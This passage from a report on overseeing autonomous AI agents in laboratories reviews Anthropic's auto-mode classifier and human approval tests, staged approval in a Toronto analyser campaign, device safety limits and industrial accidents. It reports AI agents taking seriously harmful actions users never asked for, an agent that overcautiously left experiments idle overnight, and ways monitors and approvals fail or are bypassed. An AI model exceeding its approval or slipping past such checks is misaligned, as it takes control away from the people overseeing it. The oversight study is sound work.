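This looks like a much steeper version of Mackworth's decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show each tester the command. If people who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to get past 50 of them, part of the difference may reflect who they were rather than how tired they had become.

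### What a person adds to the classifier

In Anthropic's test, people rarely caught dangerous commands that an automatic classifier missed, so using both added little protection. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused 6 of them, about 5%. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

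Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that fooled the classifier, compared with 13.6% of commands overall. At the overall rate, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The 5% figure is imprecise because there were so few cases, but its plausible range of 2% to 11% is still below 13.6%. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both people and the classifier. An operator who assumes that the two checks fail independently will therefore overestimate the protection they provide.

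The human check stopped six commands that the classifier had missed, which would still be worthwhile if each could have killed someone. But 110 commands got past both checks, so a laboratory that relied on human review to catch the classifier's mistakes would have caught about one in twenty.

### How far the result applies to laboratories

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want auto mode to do well. It reports that users on its business plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The article doesn't include the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they happened to be ones the classifier catches easily. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier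 missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode also resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

A detection rate by itself can also mislead, because it doesn't separate good judgment from a general readiness to refuse. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on vigilance research, describes this problem. Someone who refused 13.6% of all requests at random would match the testers' score without being able to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe requests. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests, so if the testers refused safe requests at a similar rate, they had some ability to spot danger, but not much.

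Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier's checks mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

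Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the sessions, and because people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

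A laboratory differs from this setting in ways that could make people either better or worse at checking. The testers had nothing to lose, since they were not working on their own projects, whereas a chemist who might breathe in a toxic gas would presumably read more carefully. A safety officer who spends ten minutes on each request may also check more carefully than a programmer who wants to clear a prompt. But every tester met a dangerous command within one session, while a laboratory reviewer might go months without seeing one.

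The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a trained reviewer would stop a dangerous experiment. The classifier's 89% doesn't apply to laboratories either, because the classifier looks for things like deleted files and leaked passwords. AI hazard checkers for chemistry need separate tests. The finding most likely to apply to laboratories is that people become less careful after many harmless requests, since it is consistent with decades of research on other tasks.

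Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. In its earlier post, it conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. Its evidence shows only that the classifier does better than people who click through prompts, not that it does better than a careful reviewer, so a laboratory with hazardous materials would need to find out which kind of reviewer it has.

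### Single requests and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. This could favor staged approval, in which people authorize a plan with stated limits instead of each action.

They may well do so, but the two percentages don't prove it, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose that users had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, whether they saw it alone or in a plan, and that they rejected any plan with at least one step they disliked. The share of plans they rejected would be:

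1 − 0.97ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps. For a plan with 16 steps this comes to 39%. Users could therefore reject 39% of plans without paying any more attention to each step than they do now.

People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A programmer may prefer a different method or remember a requirement missing from the first message. Rejecting a plan causes little disruption because the agent hasn't started work, but rejecting a single command halfway through a job causes more, which may discourage people from doing it.

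A better test would hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many reviewers found it, as Anthropic did with single commands. Reviewers might do better with a plan than with single commands because they would see the step's purpose and how it combined with the others. But they might also skim a long plan and miss the dangerous step.

### What experienced users do instead

Many people opt out of approving each action when they have a choice. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Narayanan and Kapoor roughly predicted this when they argued that full approval rarely lasts.

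Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers a more hopeful interpretation. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude's starting and stopping. Anthropic suggests that experienced users still oversee Claude, but have moved from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

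The Decoder's news article on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is more sceptical and emphasizes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interruptions also weaken Anthropic's interpretation. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical information or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about danger. The interruptions are good evidence that people were following the work, but not that they would have noticed a rare hazard.

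Human involvement also seems to fall as the work gets harder. In a separate sample of agents that Anthropic's customers built, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether people were involved and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

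Watching an AI and interrupting it when needed suits software because programmers can test the code before they release it and often undo mistakes. Anthropic points out that people may be slower to adopt this approach where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Only 0.8% of the actions in its sample appeared to be irreversible, but a person who interrupts a robot after it has mixed two reactive liquids may be too late.

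The sample of nearly a million actions included a group that involved moving metallic sodium and containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories. These actions scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy on Anthropic's ten-point scales. The low autonomy score suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. Anthropic could not tell whether such actions were real or simulated.

### Scientists who check an agent's work

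Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied people closer to those who would supervise an autonomous laboratory. They observed biologists and computer scientists testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks in a computational biology laboratory. They describe individual cases and don't measure how often the scientists caught mistakes. The tasks involved data analysis, so nobody was approving work with dangerous materials.

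In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's automatic check. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the mistake only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

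An AI agent running a chemical process might make the right product in the right amount by a method that nearly caused a fire. A reviewer who looked only at the product would approve the method for the next batch.

Reviewing the method takes much more reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see Claude's explanations, a similar precaution meant to keep the agent from persuading it to allow something.

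Ryo had a faster way to check another task, in which the agent had to work out when a walking fly's feet were on the ground. He looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If the two lines didn't alternate, he knew something had gone wrong. This took little time because Ryo knew how flies walk and had chosen a signal that would reveal a serious mistake.

Even this check could miss an error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list as zero and others as one. If an agent moved data between them without adjusting for this, every label would be off by one video frame, but the program would run without an error message and the graph would look normal. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the labels with the original video. The equivalent in a chemical laboratory would be to compare the agent's record with the instrument's own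 readings.

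## Approving an experiment in stages

Staged approval is meant to avoid the stream of requests that makes reviewers careless. A person authorizes a plan with stated limits, and the AI system works within them without asking about each step. It has to ask for permission at set points and before doing anything the limits don't allow. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, which may mean they read plans more carefully.

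### From a plan to a permission

Suppose a chemist wants to know which of several solvents works best in a reaction. The AI system drafts a plan listing the materials, instruments and experiments. The chemist corrects the plan and sets limits, such as five permitted solvents, a maximum temperature and no more than 40 experiments. Software checks each request against these limits before it reaches an instrument. Experiments within the limits go ahead without further approval. If the AI system requests a sixth solvent, the software refuses, and the system has to ask the chemist.

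The plan may also contain hold points, which are steps that must not begin until a named person approves them. The chemist might allow ten small experiments and then require a stop. After reading the results, the chemist can let the work continue, change the plan or end it.

Software can enforce only the limits it can check. It can count experiments and compare temperatures, but it can't apply an instruction such as "do nothing dangerous". The chemist has to turn each worry into a number or a list, and these limits don't protect against dangers nobody thought of.

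Limits can also cover changes made to a procedure after approval, as when AutoDNA's agents moved an experiment to a different heater. The person approving the experiment could list acceptable substitutes beforehand, and the agents would need permission to use any others.

### Fewer decisions, with more at stake in each

Staged approval can reduce the number of decisions. In the six optimization rounds of the Ginkgo project, a person approving each recipe would have made 29,527 decisions, compared with 480 for approving whole plates and six for approving whole rounds. But each of those six decisions would have covered almost 5,000 recipes on average, so one careless approval could have let through thousands of bad ones.

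A simple example shows what a laboratory gains and loses. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and all of them contain the same mistake. A reviewer who approves each step separately has a one in ten chance of noticing the mistake each time, and stops the work on noticing it. A reviewer who studies the whole plan has an even chance. If there is a hold point after ten steps, the second reviewer gets another even chance there. These probabilities are invented, but they give the following results:

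| Method | Chance that the first bad step goes ahead | Average number of bad steps that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | 90% | 9 |
| Approve the whole plan | 50% | 50 |
| Approve the plan, with a hold point after ten steps | 50% | 27.5 |

Approving each step is best if a bad step only wastes a sample, because the reviewer soon notices and stops the rest. If a single bad step could poison someone, it is better to approve the plan, because the reviewer is more likely to catch the mistake before anything happens. The hold point nearly halves the average number of bad steps, but it does not prevent the first one.

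The example assumes that a reviewer who has missed a mistake is as likely as before to notice it next time. In practice, a reviewer who has missed it nine times will probably miss it again. A hold point has an advantage here, because the reviewer sees the results of the first ten steps as well as the plan.

### The Toronto campaign

In a November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues describe using staged approval on a real chemical analyser at the University of Toronto. The analyser separates a liquid mixture into its components and helps identify each by its mass. The team wanted to find which of six oxidants, each used at four strengths, produced the most of an organic dye. With four controls, there were 28 samples on one plate.

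The AI agent proposed the mixtures, and experimental chemists reviewed them. People then prepared the whole plate by hand. During the campaign, the agent decided which sample to measure next, sent it to the analyser and interpreted the reading, but it did not start any reactions.

Before the agent could begin the campaign, a card appeared in its conversation with the researcher, with buttons to approve or deny. The approved limits fixed:

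- the goal of the campaign and the measure of success
- the samples that the agent could use
- the analyser's settings and the volume of each injection (one injection is one measurement of one sample)
- the maximum number of injections, which was 20 at first

The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch that allowed the agent to act. After that, the agent needed no further approval for injections within the limits.

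The agent could reach the analyser only through requests, each of which went through several checks. Software on the laboratory's server checked that the switch was on, that nobody had pressed the emergency stop, and that the request was within the limits. The database confirmed that the sample existed. Software on the analyser's own computer then checked that the method was on an approved list, that nobody else was using the machine, and that its queue had room.

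During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the analyser | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's access | 1 |
| The analyser's queue was full | 1 |

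The 465 calls included tasks such as reading files and analysing data, so refusals made up a larger share of the agent's attempts to use the analyser than of all its calls. Ten of the refusals happened when the agent tried to submit a sample, while 31 submissions went through. Each refusal came with an error message that gave the reason, and the agent changed its approach. For example, when its access was off, it posted the request for the researcher to review.

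All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. The record shows only that nobody wrote to the agent, so the researcher may have been watching the screen for part of this period.

The campaign's chemistry worked. It produced usable data for 26 of the 28 samples, and the agent correctly suspected that the other two had failed because someone had not transferred the liquid properly. A separate analysis with the manufacturer's software identified the same sample as the best.

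The campaign was a mild test of the limits, though, because the agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed its allowed number of injections. The refusals usefully prevented duplicates and collisions between users, but they don't show how the system would handle an agent that kept trying to exceed its limits.

### What the Toronto safeguards left open

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 so that the agent could measure every sample. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record and bypassed the approval step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their design.

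The change was harmless because the campaign used 20 injections, which was within the original limit. But a limit that a researcher can change without a second approval is only as reliable as that researcher's judgment at the time. Someone in a hurry could raise a temperature limit for a dangerous material the same way.

The limit also did not cover another 12 injections that took place outside the campaign. The agent had submitted 11 of them through a route for single measurements before the researcher approved the campaign. A laboratory that wants to cap the total work would have to count submissions through every route to the instrument.

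During the campaign, nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button, which cancels the agent's current turn. The emergency stop is designed to block new requests and keep the agent from resuming until a person releases it, but it can't interrupt an injection that has already started. This is acceptable for an analyser that takes minutes to process a tiny sample, but an emergency stop for a heated reactor would have to act on the reactor itself.

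The campaign also had no real hold point, where an undesirable result pauses the work until a person decides whether to continue. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a campaign with one. Their evidence therefore covers the first half of staged approval, in which a person sets limits and the agent works within them. It reveals little about whether the agent would check back with a person at the right moment.

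The biggest gap for hazardous work is that the checks covered operations but not chemistry. The software checked whether a sample was on the list, but not whether its contents might react violently. In this experiment, the chemists had judged that risk before anyone mixed anything. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent, such as El Agente Seguro, to assess hazards before a person approves the limits. This assessment would matter much more in the team's planned next step, in which the experiment's AI agent would choose each new mixture and a person or an approved machine would prepare it.

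### Limits stored with each instrument

The Toronto team wrote its checks for one analyser. In August 2026, Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard, a more general system meant to let AI agents operate any device with a programmable interface. Anthropic began developing it with Janelia, a biology research campus in Virginia, and first offered it to a limited group of laboratories and manufacturers.

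Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into instructions for the device. Users describe the device in ordinary language, including facts that used to be in a paper manual or known to an experienced technician. They can write these descriptions themselves or have an AI agent interview them. The driver then produces a reference file where any agent can look up what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

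Keeping the limits with the device makes staged approval easier. A person who approves a plan doesn't have to remember how fast a centrifuge may spin, because that limit applies to every plan. *Holding the Light* (2026), the quantum-computing company QuEra's account of its trial, reports that the standard enforces device limits and emergency stops independently of the AI model.

A device's limits can't make every plan safe. An oven may be able to reach a temperature at which a particular mixture explodes, so the person who approves the plan still has to set a lower limit for that mixture. The limits also depend on the people who describe the device. If a technician forgets to mention a hazard in an interview, it will be missing from the file.

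There is little independent evidence about how well the limits work. *Model Hardware Standard*, an article by the technology company noze, summarizes the most relevant test, which comes from Carnegie Mellon University. The team created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. Six is a small sample, and the researchers chose the faults in advance. The specification was not yet public on 29 August, according to the article, so outsiders could not examine it.

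### Scripts that a person can read first

Agents that use the standard can turn what they learn into fixed scripts. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, so it no longer had to reason about each adjustment.

QuEra used the same approach for lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. When a disturbance knocks one off its frequency, an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to bring it back. Claude experimented on a test laser and wrote a recovery program, which succeeded in 695 of 700 trials. The program took about 1 to 14 seconds and correctly reported all five failures.

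Neither a person nor an AI agent that stopped to think could have approved each adjustment at that speed. But QuEra describes the result as a "deterministic, fully inspectable program", and it runs without Claude. A person can therefore approve the program once for all future runs, as long as nobody edits it.

This seems a promising way to combine machine speed with human approval, but the approval still depends on somebody who can understand the program and actually inspects it. QuEra says its staff reviewed every step of development. Its laser specialist also stopped the agent more than once before it spent time on ideas that looked right but were wrong.

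The more serious problem is that Claude had to experiment before there was a script to approve. While tuning the laser's controls, it tried about 12,500 settings, and whenever a setting made the laser lose its frequency, the system restored an earlier one. A laser can recover from a bad setting, but if an agent learned to control a reactor this way, one bad setting might burn down the laboratory. For hazardous work, the agent would have to learn on a simulation or a harmless substitute, and a person would have to approve the move to the real material as a separate stage.

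According to noze, the agent in QuEra's trial often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. This lost only time, because a laser can sit idle safely. QuEra's team preferred the delays to an agent that was not cautious enough.

### The foaming error at Genentech

A trial at Genentech, a biotechnology company, showed that an agent can stay within its instructions and still make a problem worse. Claude was coordinating a robot arm, a liquid dispenser and a plate reader to measure protein in samples. Some samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software faults. According to R&D World, Claude's first response produced more foam.

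noze explains that Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred up the liquid. Genentech's researchers told it that bubbles were the cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into reusable instructions for later work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical and spatial reasoning has limits that still require expert oversight.

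Here the mistake wasted some protein. But retrying is a natural response to an error message, and if a reaction is starting to overheat, a second attempt could add more fuel. A limit on temperature or volume might not catch this early enough, because each attempt could be within the limit. A better rule would let the agent retry an ordinary software command, but make it stop and ask after any unexpected physical result.

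Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, a review of AI in the development of biological manufacturing. They argue that a laboratory should define when the AI may act and when it may only suggest, and should require a human checkpoint whenever measurements fall outside the expected range. They also recommend recording what the instruments measured, what the AI proposed and what the machines did. A person called in at a checkpoint needs that record to understand what has happened.

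### Rehearsing the experiment in simulation

A simulation can reveal some mistakes before a person has to decide anything. VERID, a system from Google, keeps a digital copy of the laboratory that tracks where each plate is and how much liquid each container holds. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* that an agent must run each block of commands on this copy before the real machines will accept it. The simulation skips waiting times, so the agent can quickly test and correct a long procedure.

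In one experiment, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent then switched to seven tips for mixing. A human reviewer would almost certainly have missed the 0.8 mm difference.

However, the simulation missed a different fault. The agent had to dilute several dyes repeatedly, halving the concentration each time, but for most of them each step reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent noticed the discrepancy and guessed that the liquid had not mixed properly. A person who watched the video found that the pipette was working at the very bottom of each well, where the dense dye collected, and that some tips were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, the factor rose to between 1.92 and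 1.99.

The simulation tracked volumes and positions, but not how dye settles in a well. Delley and colleagues say VERID also checks proposed actions against rules about which chemicals are compatible. But their experiments used only dye and water, so they provide no evidence about how well it would catch a dangerous mixture. A simulation is least reliable for reactions that nobody has studied, and autonomous laboratories exist partly to study those. A reviewer should therefore know which hazards a simulation can represent before relying on a successful simulated run.

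Simulations can also help people choose limits. Liu and colleagues replayed the Toronto campaign with stored measurements and varied the number of injections the agent was allowed. The agent never found the best sample with a limit of one or two, but always found it with eight or more, usually at about the seventh injection. When it had enough injections for all 28 samples, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best sample only at the 21st injection.

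The result for 28 injections comes from a single run and may not be typical, but it suggests that a generous limit can lead an agent to run more experiments without finding the answer sooner. If each experiment carried some risk, a person could approve a small number at first and let the agent ask for more.

### Who reviews the plan

The value of a plan review depends heavily on the reviewer. AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's request into instructions for a chemistry robot. Before any instructions reach the robot, the system gives the proposed procedure back to a language model with a checklist of items such as units, timing and transfers between plates. It can repeat this check several times before a person reviews the procedure.

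*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that researchers tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, ten times each. A checklist helped the model get the steps right, while asking it to look for errors without a checklist caught wrong amounts better. Checking without a checklist sometimes introduced unnecessary steps, such as adding water twice.

Results improved considerably when an expert systems engineer worked with AutoLabs, but the expert still missed some errors. In one case the procedure left out the stirring speed, and in another an unintended delay ruined the timing of an experiment. A missing stirring command can be serious because in some reactions poor mixing lets heat build up in one place.

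When non-experts answered AutoLabs's questions about what they wanted, the resulting procedures were less accurate than when AutoLabs worked without human input. This is a concern for systems such as AutoDNA that are meant for people without specialist training. If the same person orders and approves an experiment, the approval may add nothing or even do harm. A laboratory could let anyone propose an experiment but require a qualified person to approve it.

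These findings come from one laboratory and one robot, and the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments. The study also measured whether instructions were correct. Correctness is related to safety, but a procedure can follow the scientist's request exactly and still be dangerous.

### Checking the results afterwards

Staged approval also includes some review after the fact, because a person at a hold point reviews the previous stage before allowing the next. The A-Lab in Berkeley shows the value and limits of such review. It had to correct its 2023 paper in *Nature* after outside researchers questioned whether the materials it reported were new and whether the data supported the claims.

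Outside reviewers found problems the original team had missed. But Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. If outsiders take several months to question a result, the laboratory may already have built many further experiments on it. A hold point between campaigns would let people check a surprising result before the AI system relies on it.

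Readers who learn that a claim was wrong can stop relying on it, but a correction can't undo the exposure of people who have already breathed a toxic gas. An infection may also have spread to people the laboratory can't identify.

Reviewing a stage after it has run is most useful when that stage is too small to do serious harm. If a reaction gets unexpectedly warm in a tiny sample, a reviewer can refuse to approve the larger, more dangerous batch.

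### Where hold points belong

A hold point is worth the delay when the next step could make the earlier approval unreliable. Three such steps justify a hold point in almost any laboratory that handles hazardous materials.

The first is the introduction of a new material. A reviewer who approved a list of ingredients considered those ingredients and their combinations, but adding an eleventh material to a list of ten creates ten new pairs to check. In the Ginkgo project, staff had to buy and load any new reagent, which gave them a natural opportunity to stop and think. A laboratory with a large stock of chemicals already connected to its robots would need to create that opportunity deliberately.

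An increase in scale is just as important. A reacting mixture generates heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. A vessel ten times as wide and of the same shape holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface area, so a mixture that stays cool in a small tube may overheat in a tank. Helleckes and colleagues see the greatest promise for autonomous laboratories at volumes below about a quarter of a litre, and expect safety, regulation and complex fluid flow to limit them more as volumes approach factory scale.

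The agent should also need a person's approval for any irreversible step, such as opening a sealed container, combining reactive liquids or moving material out of a protected area. This review is the last chance to prevent harm, so the reviewer should check the instrument readings directly as well as the agent's account of them.

The process must be able to wait safely at each hold point. At the A-Lab, a jam or spill halts the work and alerts a graduate student, who may be asleep and can log in remotely to look at the cameras. That may be adequate for powders in a jar, but it would be a poor arrangement for a reaction that needs constant cooling. The hold point for such a reaction should come before it starts, while the ingredients are still separate.

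### Pressure to remove the hold points

Some people will object that competition will force laboratories to drop hold points. A laboratory that waits for human approval will produce results more slowly than one that doesn't, and managers can count the hours their robots spend idle more easily than the accidents that hold points prevented. Governments add to the pressure. Michael Witherell, the director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which helps to run the A-Lab, told Scientific American that "we need to go faster than China".

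The objection is strong against approving every action but weaker against a few well-placed hold points. AutoDNA's longest run took almost 163 hours, and three hold points of four hours each would have made it about 7% longer. A laboratory that works 100 times as fast as a person would still work about 93 times as fast if its runs took 7% longer. The delay would be larger if requests arrived at night and waited until morning, so it would help to schedule hold points for working hours.

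Even a 7% delay may be unwelcome in a close race, and a laboratory that has gone a year without an accident may conclude that it no longer needs the hold points. Safety staff who don't answer to the project's manager could resist pressure to drop the hold points better than the researchers could. National rules could impose the same delay on every laboratory in a country, although they wouldn't remove the pressure to keep up with laboratories abroad.

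Convenience may be enough to threaten staged approval, even without competition. When the injection limit went up from 20 to 30, the Toronto researcher wanted more data, and the software had no proper way to request it. Nobody has suggested that the researcher was racing a rival. A laboratory can reduce the temptation to bypass approval by making amendments quick to request, while requiring a second person to approve any change that affects safety.

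## Watching a running process and stopping it in time

A fault can develop between two hold points, while the system has permission to work and no review is due. A person can then prevent harm only by noticing the fault and acting in time. The chemical industry has decades of experience with this problem.

### Process safety time

A person has to act within the process safety time, which runs from a fault to the resulting harm. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial companies, takes this definition from an international standard and adds that a safety system should be fast enough even in the worst case. Chevron's *Process Safety Time* (2026), a set of slides from the oil company, ends the interval slightly earlier, when the process crosses a hazardous threshold.

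A person can prevent the harm only if:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < process safety time

The time to act includes the wait for the process to respond, since a vessel keeps warming after someone turns on the cooling water. Some of that time has already passed when the alarm sounds, because it is counted from the fault. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation for chemical engineers, describes the operator's time as the gap between the alarm and the point where automatic protection takes over. Setting the alarm close to that point leaves the operator little time, but an alarm set too far from it goes off when nothing is wrong.

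A long process safety time doesn't help if nobody notices the fault. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank for about 41 minutes. Staff pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 am and the vapour exploded almost immediately, so detection had used up nearly all of the available time. In guidance responding to the recommendations that followed, UKOPA, an association of British pipeline operators, asks for control rooms in which operators can "reliably detect, diagnose, and respond to potential incidents".

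The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators need to be able to carry out "their defined response before the plant condition escalates". A defined response is one worked out beforehand, so the operator doesn't have to invent it while the alarm is sounding.

Even then, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a company claim that an ordinary safety alarm with a human response reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most. The company must assume that the alarm and the operator together will fail in at least one in ten emergencies. To claim more, it has to treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system and meet a stricter standard.

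Operators who stopped nine emergencies in ten would still do far better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the tasks are very different, because an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while a permission request looks much the same whether the command is safe or dangerous.

Designers of nuclear power stations avoid relying on quick human action. A common rule is that automatic systems must keep the plant safe for the first 30 minutes after a fault, although the period varies between countries. Operators may act sooner, but the design can't depend on it. This gives them time to work out what has happened before they have to act.

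### Ten minutes at T2 Laboratories

On 19 December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida. The explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes what happened in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

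T2 was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. Workers put the ingredients for the first step into the reactor, and the operator heated them until they began to react. The reaction then produced enough heat to continue by itself, so the operator would have switched the heating off. After that, cooling water around the reactor had to carry the heat away, but this time the temperature kept rising.

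| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7:30 am | The operator starts the batch |
| About 11:00 am | The operator starts heating it |
| 1:23 pm | A colleague phones the two owners, who are off site, to report a cooling problem |
| The next few minutes | The owners return, and one goes to the control room and then to the reactor. Several alarms sound. He motions employees to get away and goes back to the control room |
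| 1:33 pm | The reactor bursts |

The process safety time was longer than the ten minutes between the call and the explosion, because the cooling had failed at some unknown time before the call. The site had backup water, but the operator couldn't get it quickly. The procedures in use that day also had no emergency instructions for a loss of cooling, although an earlier version had told operators to fully open the water supply valve and a bypass valve. Part of the remaining time was therefore spent fetching somebody who might know what to do.

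Opening the valves might not have worked. The CSB couldn't tell which part of the cooling system had failed, and opening them would have done little good if, for example, the supply pipe was blocked.

The operators were also unaware of a second, more violent reaction that began about 17°C above the temperature at which they normally started cooling. When the CSB reproduced it in small sealed containers, the pressure rose by 32,000 pounds per square inch (psi) a minute. At that rate, the pressure would take 1.5 seconds to climb from 400 psi, where the reactor's emergency vent opened, to 1,200 psi, the vessel's original design pressure. The CSB concluded that once this reaction was under way, a vent of any size set to open at 400 psi would probably have been useless. The operators had minutes to restore the cooling before the reaction became too fast for them to stop.

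Several safeguards were missing:

- The reactor had no emergency source of cooling, and one stuck valve could disable the normal supply.
- The vent opened too late. Had it opened at 75 psi, the liquid would probably have boiled off during the first reaction and carried the heat away with it.
- A consultant had advised T2 to carry out a formal hazard study, but the CSB found no evidence that the company ever did.
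- T2 had not tested how the mixture behaved at higher temperatures. One owner had made about 110 batches in a one-litre vessel, but never heated any of them to within about 6°C of the second reaction.

Three of T2's first ten full-size batches overheated unexpectedly. Each time, the company changed the recipe and continued production. It later increased the batch size by a third without any recorded analysis. By the 175th batch, employees expected the owner to be able to control whatever happened.

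The owner's last useful action was to tell people to get away. Of the four people killed, two were leaving the reactor area and two, including the owner, were in a control room 15 metres from the reactor. A supervisor who can't save the equipment may still have time to save people, and an autonomous laboratory has an advantage because its staff can watch from another building.

The same type of accident happened again in November 2024, when a reactor almost the same size as T2's exploded at a food-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers and seriously injuring three. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026) attributes the explosion to a runaway reaction in a sugar ingredient. As at T2, the emergency vents couldn't relieve enough pressure, according to Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction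 caused Louisville reactor explosion*.

### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

Unlike the operator at T2, who knew what was wrong but lacked a way to fix it, the operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which exploded on 24 July 1994, had trouble finding out what was wrong. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the failings. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The screens gave no overview of the process, and so many alarms sounded that the operators responded less effectively. They also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

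Safety specialists usually cite 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. An operator can't diagnose anything at that rate, and silencing the alarms would take all of their time.

Industry guidance now sets targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gathers them from the main standards, and Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* adds the descriptions that EEMUA published in 1999:

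| Alarms in ten minutes | What the guidance says |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Target for normal operation |
| About 2 | Manageable, but above the target |
| 5 | Probably too many for normal operation |
| 10 | The most an operator should get during an upset |
| More than 20 | Hard to cope with, even during an upset |

The alarm rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 every ten minutes. The target for normal operation is so low because an operator may need the full ten minutes to understand an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. Many control rooms miss the target even in normal operation. Chemical Processing cites a study of 37 operator consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes under those conditions.

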